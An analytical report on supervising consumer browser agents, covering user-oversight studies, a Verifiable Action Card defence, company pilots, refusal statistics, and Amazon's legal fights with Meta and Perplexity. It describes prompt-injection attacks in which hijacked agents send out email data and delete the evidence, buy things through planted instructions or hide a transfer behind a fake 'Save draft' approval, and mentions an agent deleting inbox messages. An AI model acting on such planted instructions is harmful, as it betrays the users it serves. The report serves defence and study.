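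An obvious failure made participants more alert, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct result came in between. The numbers are small, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Participants also did better in the second half of the session, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Few consumers get such feedback about which of their past approvals were mistakes.

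People who supervise an agent face a similar problem in shopping and programming. A tidy order summary, like a passed check on code, suggests that the agent did the task correctly but doesn't prove it.

People do even worse when an attacker controls the agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants use compromised agents for realistic tasks in nine scenarios, such as managing email or choosing a job candidate. Only 8.6 percent of participants noticed the attack, and 2.7 percent identified it correctly, although 75.3 percent had felt confident that they could spot AI risks. Technical experts were more vulnerable in some scenarios because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output.

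This is the largest of the studies, but it measured whether people notice an attack while working, which is harder than judging a specific request for approval. In the email scenario, the agent secretly sent out data and then deleted the evidence. The result is therefore more relevant to advice such as Anthropic's to stop the task if Claude suddenly opens unexpected websites or discusses unrelated topics. That advice is sensible, but few users are likely to act on it in time.

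No published experiment appears to have measured how often ordinary users of ChatGPT Work, Claude in Chrome or Chrome's auto browse decline a harmful approval request involving their own accounts. The companies could count the requests users decline, but they would also need to know which ones users should have declined.

### The "Save draft" button

Even an attentive user can't make a good decision from a false description. Suppose a user asks the agent to save a money transfer as a draft, but the page's only button is labelled "Save draft" and actually submits the transfer. When the agent chooses the button, the browser displays a request such as "The assistant wants to: Save draft. Approve?" The user approves it and unknowingly submits the transfer.

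The request was misleading because the software copied its wording from the button's label, and whoever controls the page chooses that label. Irshad and colleagues use this example to illustrate an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop, in which the attacker manipulates the approval request. A real bank is unlikely to have such a button, but a fraudulent shop or sign-up form could.

The model's description of what a button does isn't necessarily safer to rely on than the button's label. The model bases its description on the same page, so it can repeat a false label even when it is working as intended. Hostile text on the page may also cause it to write a misleading summary, or one so long that the important detail is out of view.

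Reading more carefully wouldn't have helped this user, because everything on the screen matched the request.

### How the Verifiable Action Card works

Irshad and colleagues built the Verifiable Action Card to replace such descriptions. Ordinary software, not the model, writes the request from the action the browser is about to perform. The check has four stages:

1. *Reading the pending action.* Before a click or keypress that would submit something, the software inspects the button and the form around it. It extracts the destination website, the recipient, the amount and any file to upload. In the "Save draft" example, it finds a transfer of 5,000 to an unfamiliar address.
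2. *Comparing it with the request.* The software checks whether the recipient and amount appear in the instruction the user typed. It marks the action as high-risk if either doesn't, or if the user asked only for information and the agent is trying to submit something.
3. *Asking the user.* The details appear on a card in the browser's own interface, which the web page can't cover or restyle. "Deny" is the default and the most prominent button. If the details match the user's instruction, a single tap is enough to approve.
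4. *Checking at dispatch.* As the request leaves the browser, the software compares its recipient and amount with the ones the user approved. If either has changed, it stops the action and asks again.

The system also labels page text as untrusted before the model reads it. No attack succeeded when the researchers switched this labelling off, so it was not essential. The card needs no extra model calls, so it adds almost no delay beyond the time the user takes to decide.

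The researchers tested the card in a working browser on 24 scenarios, 13 of them attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. In one attack, the page replaced the recipient after the user had approved the payment. In another, the attacker's address contained the first name of someone the user had mentioned. The main results combine 293 runs with five models:

| Approval method | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
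|---|---|---|
| No approval | 78% | 80% |
| Request based on the page's label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

A request that repeated the page's label was barely better than no request. The approval card lowered the completion rate for legitimate tasks by only two percentage points compared with no approval, so most of the unfinished tasks reflect the agents' limits. Users received an average of 0.94 requests per legitimate task, and no legitimate task failed because of a wrongful refusal.

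### How far the zero can be trusted

The paper's introduction gives a range of 80 to 100 percent for attack success without the card, but its abstract and results give 68 to 100 percent. The table of results by model supports the wider range, because attacks succeeded 68 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the most runs. The 100 percent comes from Qwen3.6-27B, which had only seven runs. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120B ran the full set of scenarios. The other three, and GPT-4.1 in a separate test, had small pilot runs. With the card, no attack succeeded against any of the six models.

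The human in these tests was a program that refused every action marked as high-risk, so the zero shows only that the software flagged or stopped every attack that led to an attempted action. It doesn't show how people would respond to the card. If they approved flagged actions as readily as Yan's participants approved overreach, many attacks would succeed. The check at dispatch doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't rely on the user noticing anything. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that the protection would be weaker if users were distracted or had become used to approving requests, and they plan a study with real people.

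The researchers also wrote the scenarios themselves, and the legitimate tasks in them suit the card. When a user authorises a 20-dollar payment, the software can find "20" in the instruction. But if a user asks for a coffee maker under 50 dollars and the agent picks one for 44, "44" isn't in the instruction. Under the published rule, this legitimate order would count as high-risk if the amount appeared in the checkout form. So would a message to a plumber the user had asked the agent to find and contact, because the user couldn't have named the recipient in advance.

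People use agents largely to avoid specifying such details. If most legitimate tasks triggered a warning, users would learn to dismiss it. The software could easily check that 44 is within a limit of 50, but judging whether a particular plumber fits the request would probably require a model, which hostile text might mislead.

The card can show only what the software finds in the form, so it may omit important details, such as the total of an Amazon order. The receiving server decides what a submitted form does, so a dishonest website could do something the form didn't show. Irshad and colleagues add that the card can't stop the agent from summarising a poisoned page incorrectly or from leaking information just by opening an attacker's web address.

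Despite these limits, approval requests should take their details from the pending action and show them where the page can't alter them. Users can't rely on a request that the page or the model can write, however carefully they read it. It is still untested whether this design is enough to make people refuse harmful actions.

### Fewer questions, limits and undo

Developers can also have agents ask for approval less often and make each request easier to judge. Li and colleagues concluded that effective warnings interrupt the user's work and take little effort to verify. For the coffee maker, the agent could make a single request at checkout, showing the product, the total including delivery, the address and the return terms. Current agents often show less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes prompts that say only "Allow this action?" and finds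 that the least common kinds of approval have the most informative displays.

When an agent asks for approval less often, the user can't catch mistakes at the steps it no longer asks about. Some participants in Tang and colleagues' study wanted to choose between products themselves, and a single request at checkout would come too late for that. Warnings can also reassure people too much. Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased users' trust in the agent because users saw them as a sign of transparency. An agent that asks a clear question at checkout might therefore make the user less watchful at other steps.

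Limits set in advance, such as a spending cap, work even when the user is inattentive. But users have to commit to them, and in Yan's experiment they mostly chose to be asked instead. Setting rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but it didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them. It might save time over weeks of use, but the experiment simulated only one day.

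*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that approving a plan in advance doesn't catch errors in the details of later steps. "Always allow" is too broad. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* calls it the most common way to reduce approval fatigue and the worst for long-term security, because each use permanently expands what the agent may do without asking.

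Planning ahead may suit people better than constant supervision. The software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) did little monitoring while their agents worked, but some planned beforehand to prevent known mistakes. They had the experience to know which mistakes to expect, which a first-time user of a browser agent may lack.

When actions can be undone, the agent can act first and the user can correct mistakes later. An agent could save emails as drafts, move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them, and prefer shops that allow free cancellation. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval requests should show whether the user could reverse the action, and that irreversible actions should carry a stronger warning or need an extra confirmation. The agent could then ask less often about small, reversible steps.

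But undo protects only users who notice the problem in time, and Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed most hidden defects even though checking the agent's work was part of their task. A hijacked agent might also delete the evidence, as in Li and colleagues' email scenario. Some actions can't be undone, such as revealing a home address to a stranger. Holding outgoing emails for ten minutes would let the user stop one addressed to the wrong person, but only if they checked the outbox in that time, and it would also delay every correct email.

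## Is it safe to offer these agents to the public?

OpenAI and Anthropic released their browser agents before anyone had shown that ordinary people could supervise them. Both companies planned to manage the risk by starting with a small group of customers, monitoring their use, and widening access as protections improved. How well that plan works depends on what the companies learn at each stage. They have published detailed results from their own tests, but very little about what happened to early users.

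### What the companies learned before widening access

OpenAI tested Operator in two rounds before its release. Staff from the safety, security and product teams first attacked a version with no safeguards. OpenAI then added protections and gave the agent to outside testers in twenty countries, who together spoke two dozen languages. It advised them to avoid tasks that could cause real harm, so some worked on imitation websites, databases and emails. OpenAI acknowledged that the testers' findings might miss the worst real-world risks as a result, and cited this as a reason to start with a small group it could monitor closely.

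OpenAI first offered Operator as a preview to Pro subscribers in the United States, and replaced it with ChatGPT agent about six months later. During that time OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model and promised stricter confirmation rules after the unwanted egg purchase. The system card for ChatGPT agent reports new tests of mistakes and prompt injections, but not how often either had affected Operator's users.

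Some of those test results were a weak basis for wider access, and OpenAI listed the product's broader reach among the product's new risks. The model ignored 95 percent of irrelevant planted instructions in the visual browser, up from 89 percent for Operator's o3 version. But when an attack required the agent to fetch private data, it resisted only 67 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for Operator. These figures are for the model alone, without the monitors, confirmations and terminal limits that OpenAI added. OpenAI withheld details of the attacks its testers had found so as not to help attackers. That is a sensible precaution, but it means outsiders can't tell how far the added safeguards made up for the model's weakness.

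Anthropic's pilot of Claude for Chrome was smaller and had more explicit conditions. Anthropic admitted 1,000 Max plan subscribers and asked for testers whose computers weren't set up for safety-critical or otherwise sensitive work. The extension could not open sites in certain high-risk categories, including financial services, and Anthropic advised testers to avoid sites with legal or medical information. Before releasing the extension more widely, Anthropic wanted to study a wider range of attacks and bring their success rates "much closer to zero".

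Three months later, Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on the Max plan. The main published evidence for this decision was Opus 4.5's 1.4 percent attack success rate in an internal test, a rate that Anthropic said still left a meaningful risk. It is hard to tell whether this rate met the condition, because "much closer to zero" isn't a number and the test had changed. Anthropic also didn't report in the announcement how many of the 1,000 testers had encountered a hostile page or how many of their errands had gone wrong.

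Even a pilot without any incidents would have been weak evidence that the agent was safe to release. If none of the 1,000 testers had been harmed, the true rate of harm could still have been as high as about 0.3 percent over the same period, which would be 30,000 people among 10 million users. Attackers also have little reason to write hostile pages for 1,000 potential victims, so the threat may grow only once the product is popular. A pilot is better at revealing an agent's own mistakes, because those happen without an attacker.

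Outside research and bug bounties, such as Google's for Chrome's agent, can find flaws that a pilot misses. But they don't show how often an agent fails, and they help only if the company accepts that the flaw matters. OpenAI, for example, declined the University of Washington report on Atlas.

### The dispute over readiness

Anthropic justified its pilot partly by arguing that browser-using AI was inevitable and that competing agents were already appearing. It also said that internal testing can't reproduce the requests people make, the websites they visit, or the way malicious content appears in practice. The second argument is stronger, because competition makes research into defences more urgent but doesn't show that customers should take part in it.

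Anthropic's 2026 test is good evidence that protections have improved since the first releases. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from releasing the product. Anthropic said it would use the pilot to refine its classifiers, but it also relies on simulated web pages and professional red-teamers, neither of which requires customers.

The argument that early access is limited is now much weaker. Earlier releases went to 1,000 testers or, as a preview, to subscribers in one country, but an agent such as Gemini Tasks is free and available worldwide.

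Users can avoid giving an agent risky tasks, and providers advise them to be selective, but Simon Willison doubts that this is a realistic protection. When Anthropic announced its browser extension pilot in August 2025, he objected that attacks still succeeded 11.2 percent of the time after mitigations, and wrote that it wasn't reasonable to expect end users to judge the security risks well. Two days earlier, he had predicted that no one could build such an extension safely. He called Anthropic's approach the most open-eyed he had seen, but still expected it to fail.

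Later research on supervision supports Willison's doubt about users. Few people in Li and colleagues' study noticed that their agent was under attack. Users also can't easily choose safe tasks in advance, because a task that looks harmless may not be. In Zenity's demonstration, a request to summarize an inbox exposed the user's Google Drive, which a user would have no obvious reason to expect.

Willison's objection to the 11.2 percent attack success rate is harder to assess now. Anthropic's newer figures are far lower, though they come from its own tests. But Willison had trouble imagining that releasing such agents could be a good idea without near-complete reliability. Few everyday technologies meet that standard, and people shopping for themselves also fall for fake shops and phishing emails. It would be fairer to compare an agent with the same person doing the errand alone. The published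 attack success rates don't allow this comparison, because they measure how often selected attacks work, not how often users come to harm.

Browser agents should be held to a higher standard than people are for their own mistakes, because one hijacked agent can reach every account the user is signed in to, and an attack that works on one user's agent may work on thousands of others. Attackers can also revise their attacks until one succeeds, so a low average failure rate on last month's attacks is less reassuring than the same rate would be for a mechanical fault.

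The University of Washington researchers concluded that browser agents "aren't ready for the public". Their strongest evidence was that, in several products, little besides the model's judgement stopped one website from getting another's data. The products have changed since those tests in early 2026, and OpenAI has withdrawn Atlas, but Zenity's attacks on five agents in August 2026 suggest the underlying problem remained. The researchers' case is much weaker for an agent that only reads pages while logged out, since it has few private accounts to expose.

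The UK's National Cyber Security Centre took a more practical position and advised limiting the damage from attacks that developers may never eliminate. That advice doesn't rule out releasing an agent, but it counts against releasing one whose safety depends mainly on the model's resistance to attack.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims to have solved the problem, and Anthropic said it published its results only to show progress. Both companies concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable, but neither has said what attack success rate would be too high for a public release.

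### Harmful requests by users

Wider access also gives an agent to more people who want to misuse it. OpenAI trained its agents to refuse such requests, as well as some lawful tasks in which a mistake would be serious. Its system cards report how often they did so:

| Type of request | Agent | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit activities | Operator | 97% |
| Prohibited financial activities, such as buying regulated goods | Operator | 97% |
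| Searching for sensitive personal data | Operator | 100% |
| Tasks that invade someone's privacy | ChatGPT agent | 98.5% |
| Disallowed financial activities, such as gambling | ChatGPT agent | 97% |
| High-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | ChatGPT agent | 89% |
| Decisions on housing, jobs or credit that use highly sensitive data | ChatGPT agent | 10 of 10 |

The lowest figure is probably the least worrying for the safety of people other than the user. When an agent fails to refuse a request to move money between the user's own accounts, it mainly puts that user's savings at risk, whereas finding a stranger's private details could put the stranger in danger.

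In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator declined a user's request to order chemicals for "personal research purposes" because one of them was a regulated substance. A user can reword a refused request and try again. If each version had an independent 3 percent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be about 14 percent after five attempts and about 46 percent after 20. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a rate limit, which caps how much a user can do in a given period, makes refusals more effective.

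Rate limits also help against abuse that looks harmless in small amounts. For example, an agent has little reason to refuse to post one product review. If a user has it post 500 under different names, that is fraud, but each post may look like the first. A limit slows this down, and a reviewer who can see the account's whole history may recognise the pattern.

OpenAI said it would use automated and human review to look for abuse and act against users who broke its rules. It also forbids users from bypassing its rate limits and blocks its agents from some websites associated with illegal activity. Its descriptions of these measures don't include the rate limits, the number of accounts it has suspended, or how long abuse lasts before someone notices it, so it is impossible to estimate how much protection the measures add beyond the agents' refusals.

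OpenAI also lists watch mode among ChatGPT agent's protections against harmful requests. Having to watch the screen won't make users stop a harmful task they wanted done, but the requirement could limit large-scale abuse, because a person can't easily supervise fifty agents at once.

More capable agents can make misuse more serious. Operator succeeded at 1 percent of tasks testing whether it could help with biological laboratory work, and OpenAI rated this risk as low. Six months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with its safeguards for high biological and chemical capability activated. OpenAI described this as a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the new agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The preview of Operator could not have shown how much risk its successor would pose, so each major change in the model needs its own assessment.

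Free access may also weaken account monitoring. Paying subscribers lose money if they lose their accounts, and they have usually given a payment card that can help identify them. Free accounts cost less to replace, although a provider can make new ones harder to create by asking for a phone number or other identification.

### Why Amazon blocks shopping agents

Website owners have to deal with browser agents that their customers chose, and Amazon has objected most forcefully. On 20 September 2026, it began blocking Muse, an agent that Meta had launched less than two weeks earlier, after Meta declined a request to stop Muse from shopping on Amazon. Users saw a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent was violating conditions they had agreed to as customers, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.

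Amazon said it blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, because Meta never told it that Muse would access the store and because Muse doesn't identify itself while it browses. It also said the agent appears to capture and store customers' login details, collects data from their accounts, and bypasses the personalised parts of the shop. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent uses passwords and payment methods from secure storage without being able to see them. According to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*, Meta also says that Muse runs in a virtual machine, asks users to confirm sensitive actions, and has a monitor called Sentinel that must approve anything it sends online.

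Meta's answer covers only some of these objections. Even if the model can't see a password, Meta may still store it on its systems, which is part of what Amazon objects to. A signed-in agent can also read someone's order history without seeing the password. Meta's assurances about security don't address whether the agent should identify itself to the shop.

Amazon also has a strong commercial interest in the outcome. It offers its own shopping agents, and another company's agent might choose a different shop or ignore Amazon's advertisements. The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026) notes that blocking agents costs Amazon little for now, because consumers mostly use them to research products. If people start using them to buy, Amazon could lose sales and advertising revenue. Bishop (2026) writes in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new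 standoff over agentic shopping* that the larger fight is over who controls the shopping experience and the customer relationship.

Amazon also follows a somewhat looser rule than the one it wants for others. It compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and travel agencies, which it says businesses normally opt in to. Buy for Me, Amazon's own tool for buying from other shops, identifies itself but lets brands opt out, so a brand may have to act to stay off it. Amazon's security concerns can be genuine even though they suit its business, but they don't explain why its own agent should be the only convenient choice.

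A website that blocks an agent is in effect enforcing a sandbox rule for the user. A planted review on Amazon can't make Muse change a delivery address there if Muse can't use the site. But the user may then send the agent to a smaller shop with weaker protections. Blocking agents that identify themselves also gives developers a reason to disguise them. OpenAI's cloud browser signs its requests so that websites can recognise it, which puts it at a disadvantage if websites usually respond by blocking it.

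### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity began earlier and has tested whether the law supports such blocks. In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet gave Amazon's customers worse service, for example by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery, and put their data at risk. Amazon sued in November. In March 2026, a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from shopping on the site. The judge found that Amazon was likely to succeed under two anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law.

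Perplexity answered that the lawsuit was an attempt to protect advertising, since agents "don't have eyeballs" to see ads, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. On appeal, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) supported Perplexity on behalf of EFF, a digital rights group, and others, including Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

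On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. Comet takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers don't communicate directly with Amazon's. The court therefore held that the user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers, with the agent's help, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

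The court was also unconvinced by Amazon's cybersecurity concerns, and it considered the claim that Comet might miss the best price or product too weak to justify the ban. The judge who wrote the opinion said a ban would "impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The court was assessing the evidence Amazon had presented for a temporary order, so its decision doesn't show that Comet is secure, and Zenity's attacks suggest it isn't.

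The ruling may give less protection to agents that run on the provider's machines. Cooley warns that developers face a greater legal risk when their agents don't use the customer's computer as a relay. A remote browser such as the one in ChatGPT Work contacts the shop directly from the provider's network. Remote browsers protect the user's files better but could be legally riskier for their developers, which might push companies towards agents that run inside the user's browser.

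On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court about how its system works. The new complaint relies more on contract law, which the August ruling had left open. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the judge indicated at a November hearing that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable.

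*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that by 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to continue. Perplexity has so far avoided the ban, but no court has finally decided whether a shop may use its terms of service to keep out an agent that a customer has chosen.

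### Documented losses

The best-documented consumer loss from a browser agent is still the unwanted egg purchase of February 2025, a small loss caused by an ordinary mistake.

Other cases are less directly relevant. The safety researcher whose agent deleted messages from her inbox was using an open-source agent, not one of the consumer products. The reported damage to files was real, but deleting a file on a computer is a different kind of failure from buying the wrong product. Zenity's account takeovers, Weizman's hijacked browsers and LayerX's stolen documents were demonstrations by researchers, so they prove that serious harm was possible but not that a consumer suffered it.

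Documented losses could be rare even if harm were fairly common. A purchase or message from a hijacked agent looks like the user's own action, and someone whose address leaks may never find out how. Users whose agent makes a small mistake with a purchase will often return the product and tell nobody. Providers can see far more of this than outsiders, but they haven't published how many users complained of unwanted actions.

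A low number could also result from most people using shopping agents only for research, which gives the agents relatively few chances to lose anyone money. If so, the record so far would be a poor guide to what will happen as more agents make payments.

### Who bears the loss?

The user is usually the first person harmed by an agent's mistake. Anthropic tells users that they remain responsible for purchases Claude makes on their behalf. Amazon claims in its letter that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming any responsibility for data security. This is an opponent's description of the terms, and a court might not enforce such a disclaimer in every case.

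If the agent orders the wrong coffee maker, the user can normally return it and may lose only the postage. It is harder to say whether the user can recover a payment made by a hijacked agent. US federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50. Roughly, a charge is unauthorised if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority to use the card.

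This rule is hard to apply to an agent. Suppose the user lets it spend up to 50 dollars on a coffee maker, and instructions planted in a review make it buy a gift card for a stranger. The user never agreed to that purchase, but the shop received an order from the user's signed-in account, paid with a saved card. The bank could reasonably argue the user had given the agent apparent authority.

Visa usually asks what the consumer intended and how the merchant processed the purchase. Those questions don't clearly settle this example, because the consumer didn't intend the purchase and the merchant did nothing wrong. Refunding the user would leave someone else with the loss, and neither the shop nor the bank chose the agent or could have prevented its mistake. The agent's provider is better placed to prevent such mistakes, and would have a stronger reason to do so if it had to pay at least part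 of the cost.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling decided only who accesses a website under two anti-hacking laws, so it doesn't settle who pays. A company might still use its reasoning against users, by arguing that a person who "accessed" the shop through an agent is also responsible for what the agent did there. That argument would go well beyond the ruling, which doesn't cover a user whose agent has followed instructions on a hostile page.

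Once an agent has revealed private information such as a home address to a stranger, no one can undo the disclosure the way a bank can reverse a charge. A victim seeking compensation would have to show where the leak came from and what harm it caused, and the agent's activity may leave little evidence of either.

A lawsuit over Comet may test part of this problem, although it concerns the browser's data collection rather than its agent's actions. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* (2026) reports that two Californians allege Comet kept sending Perplexity the full address of every page they visited after they had switched off a privacy setting. One of them used the browser for online banking and medical research, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*. They filed the proposed class action on 27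 November 2026, and the court has not ruled on the allegations.

The plaintiffs want $5,000 for each violation of California's privacy law, among other remedies. Because the law sets that amount, they wouldn't have to prove how much money each disclosure cost them. A similar fixed sum could help people whose agents leak their data, but they would still have to show that a leak happened and that the provider was legally responsible.
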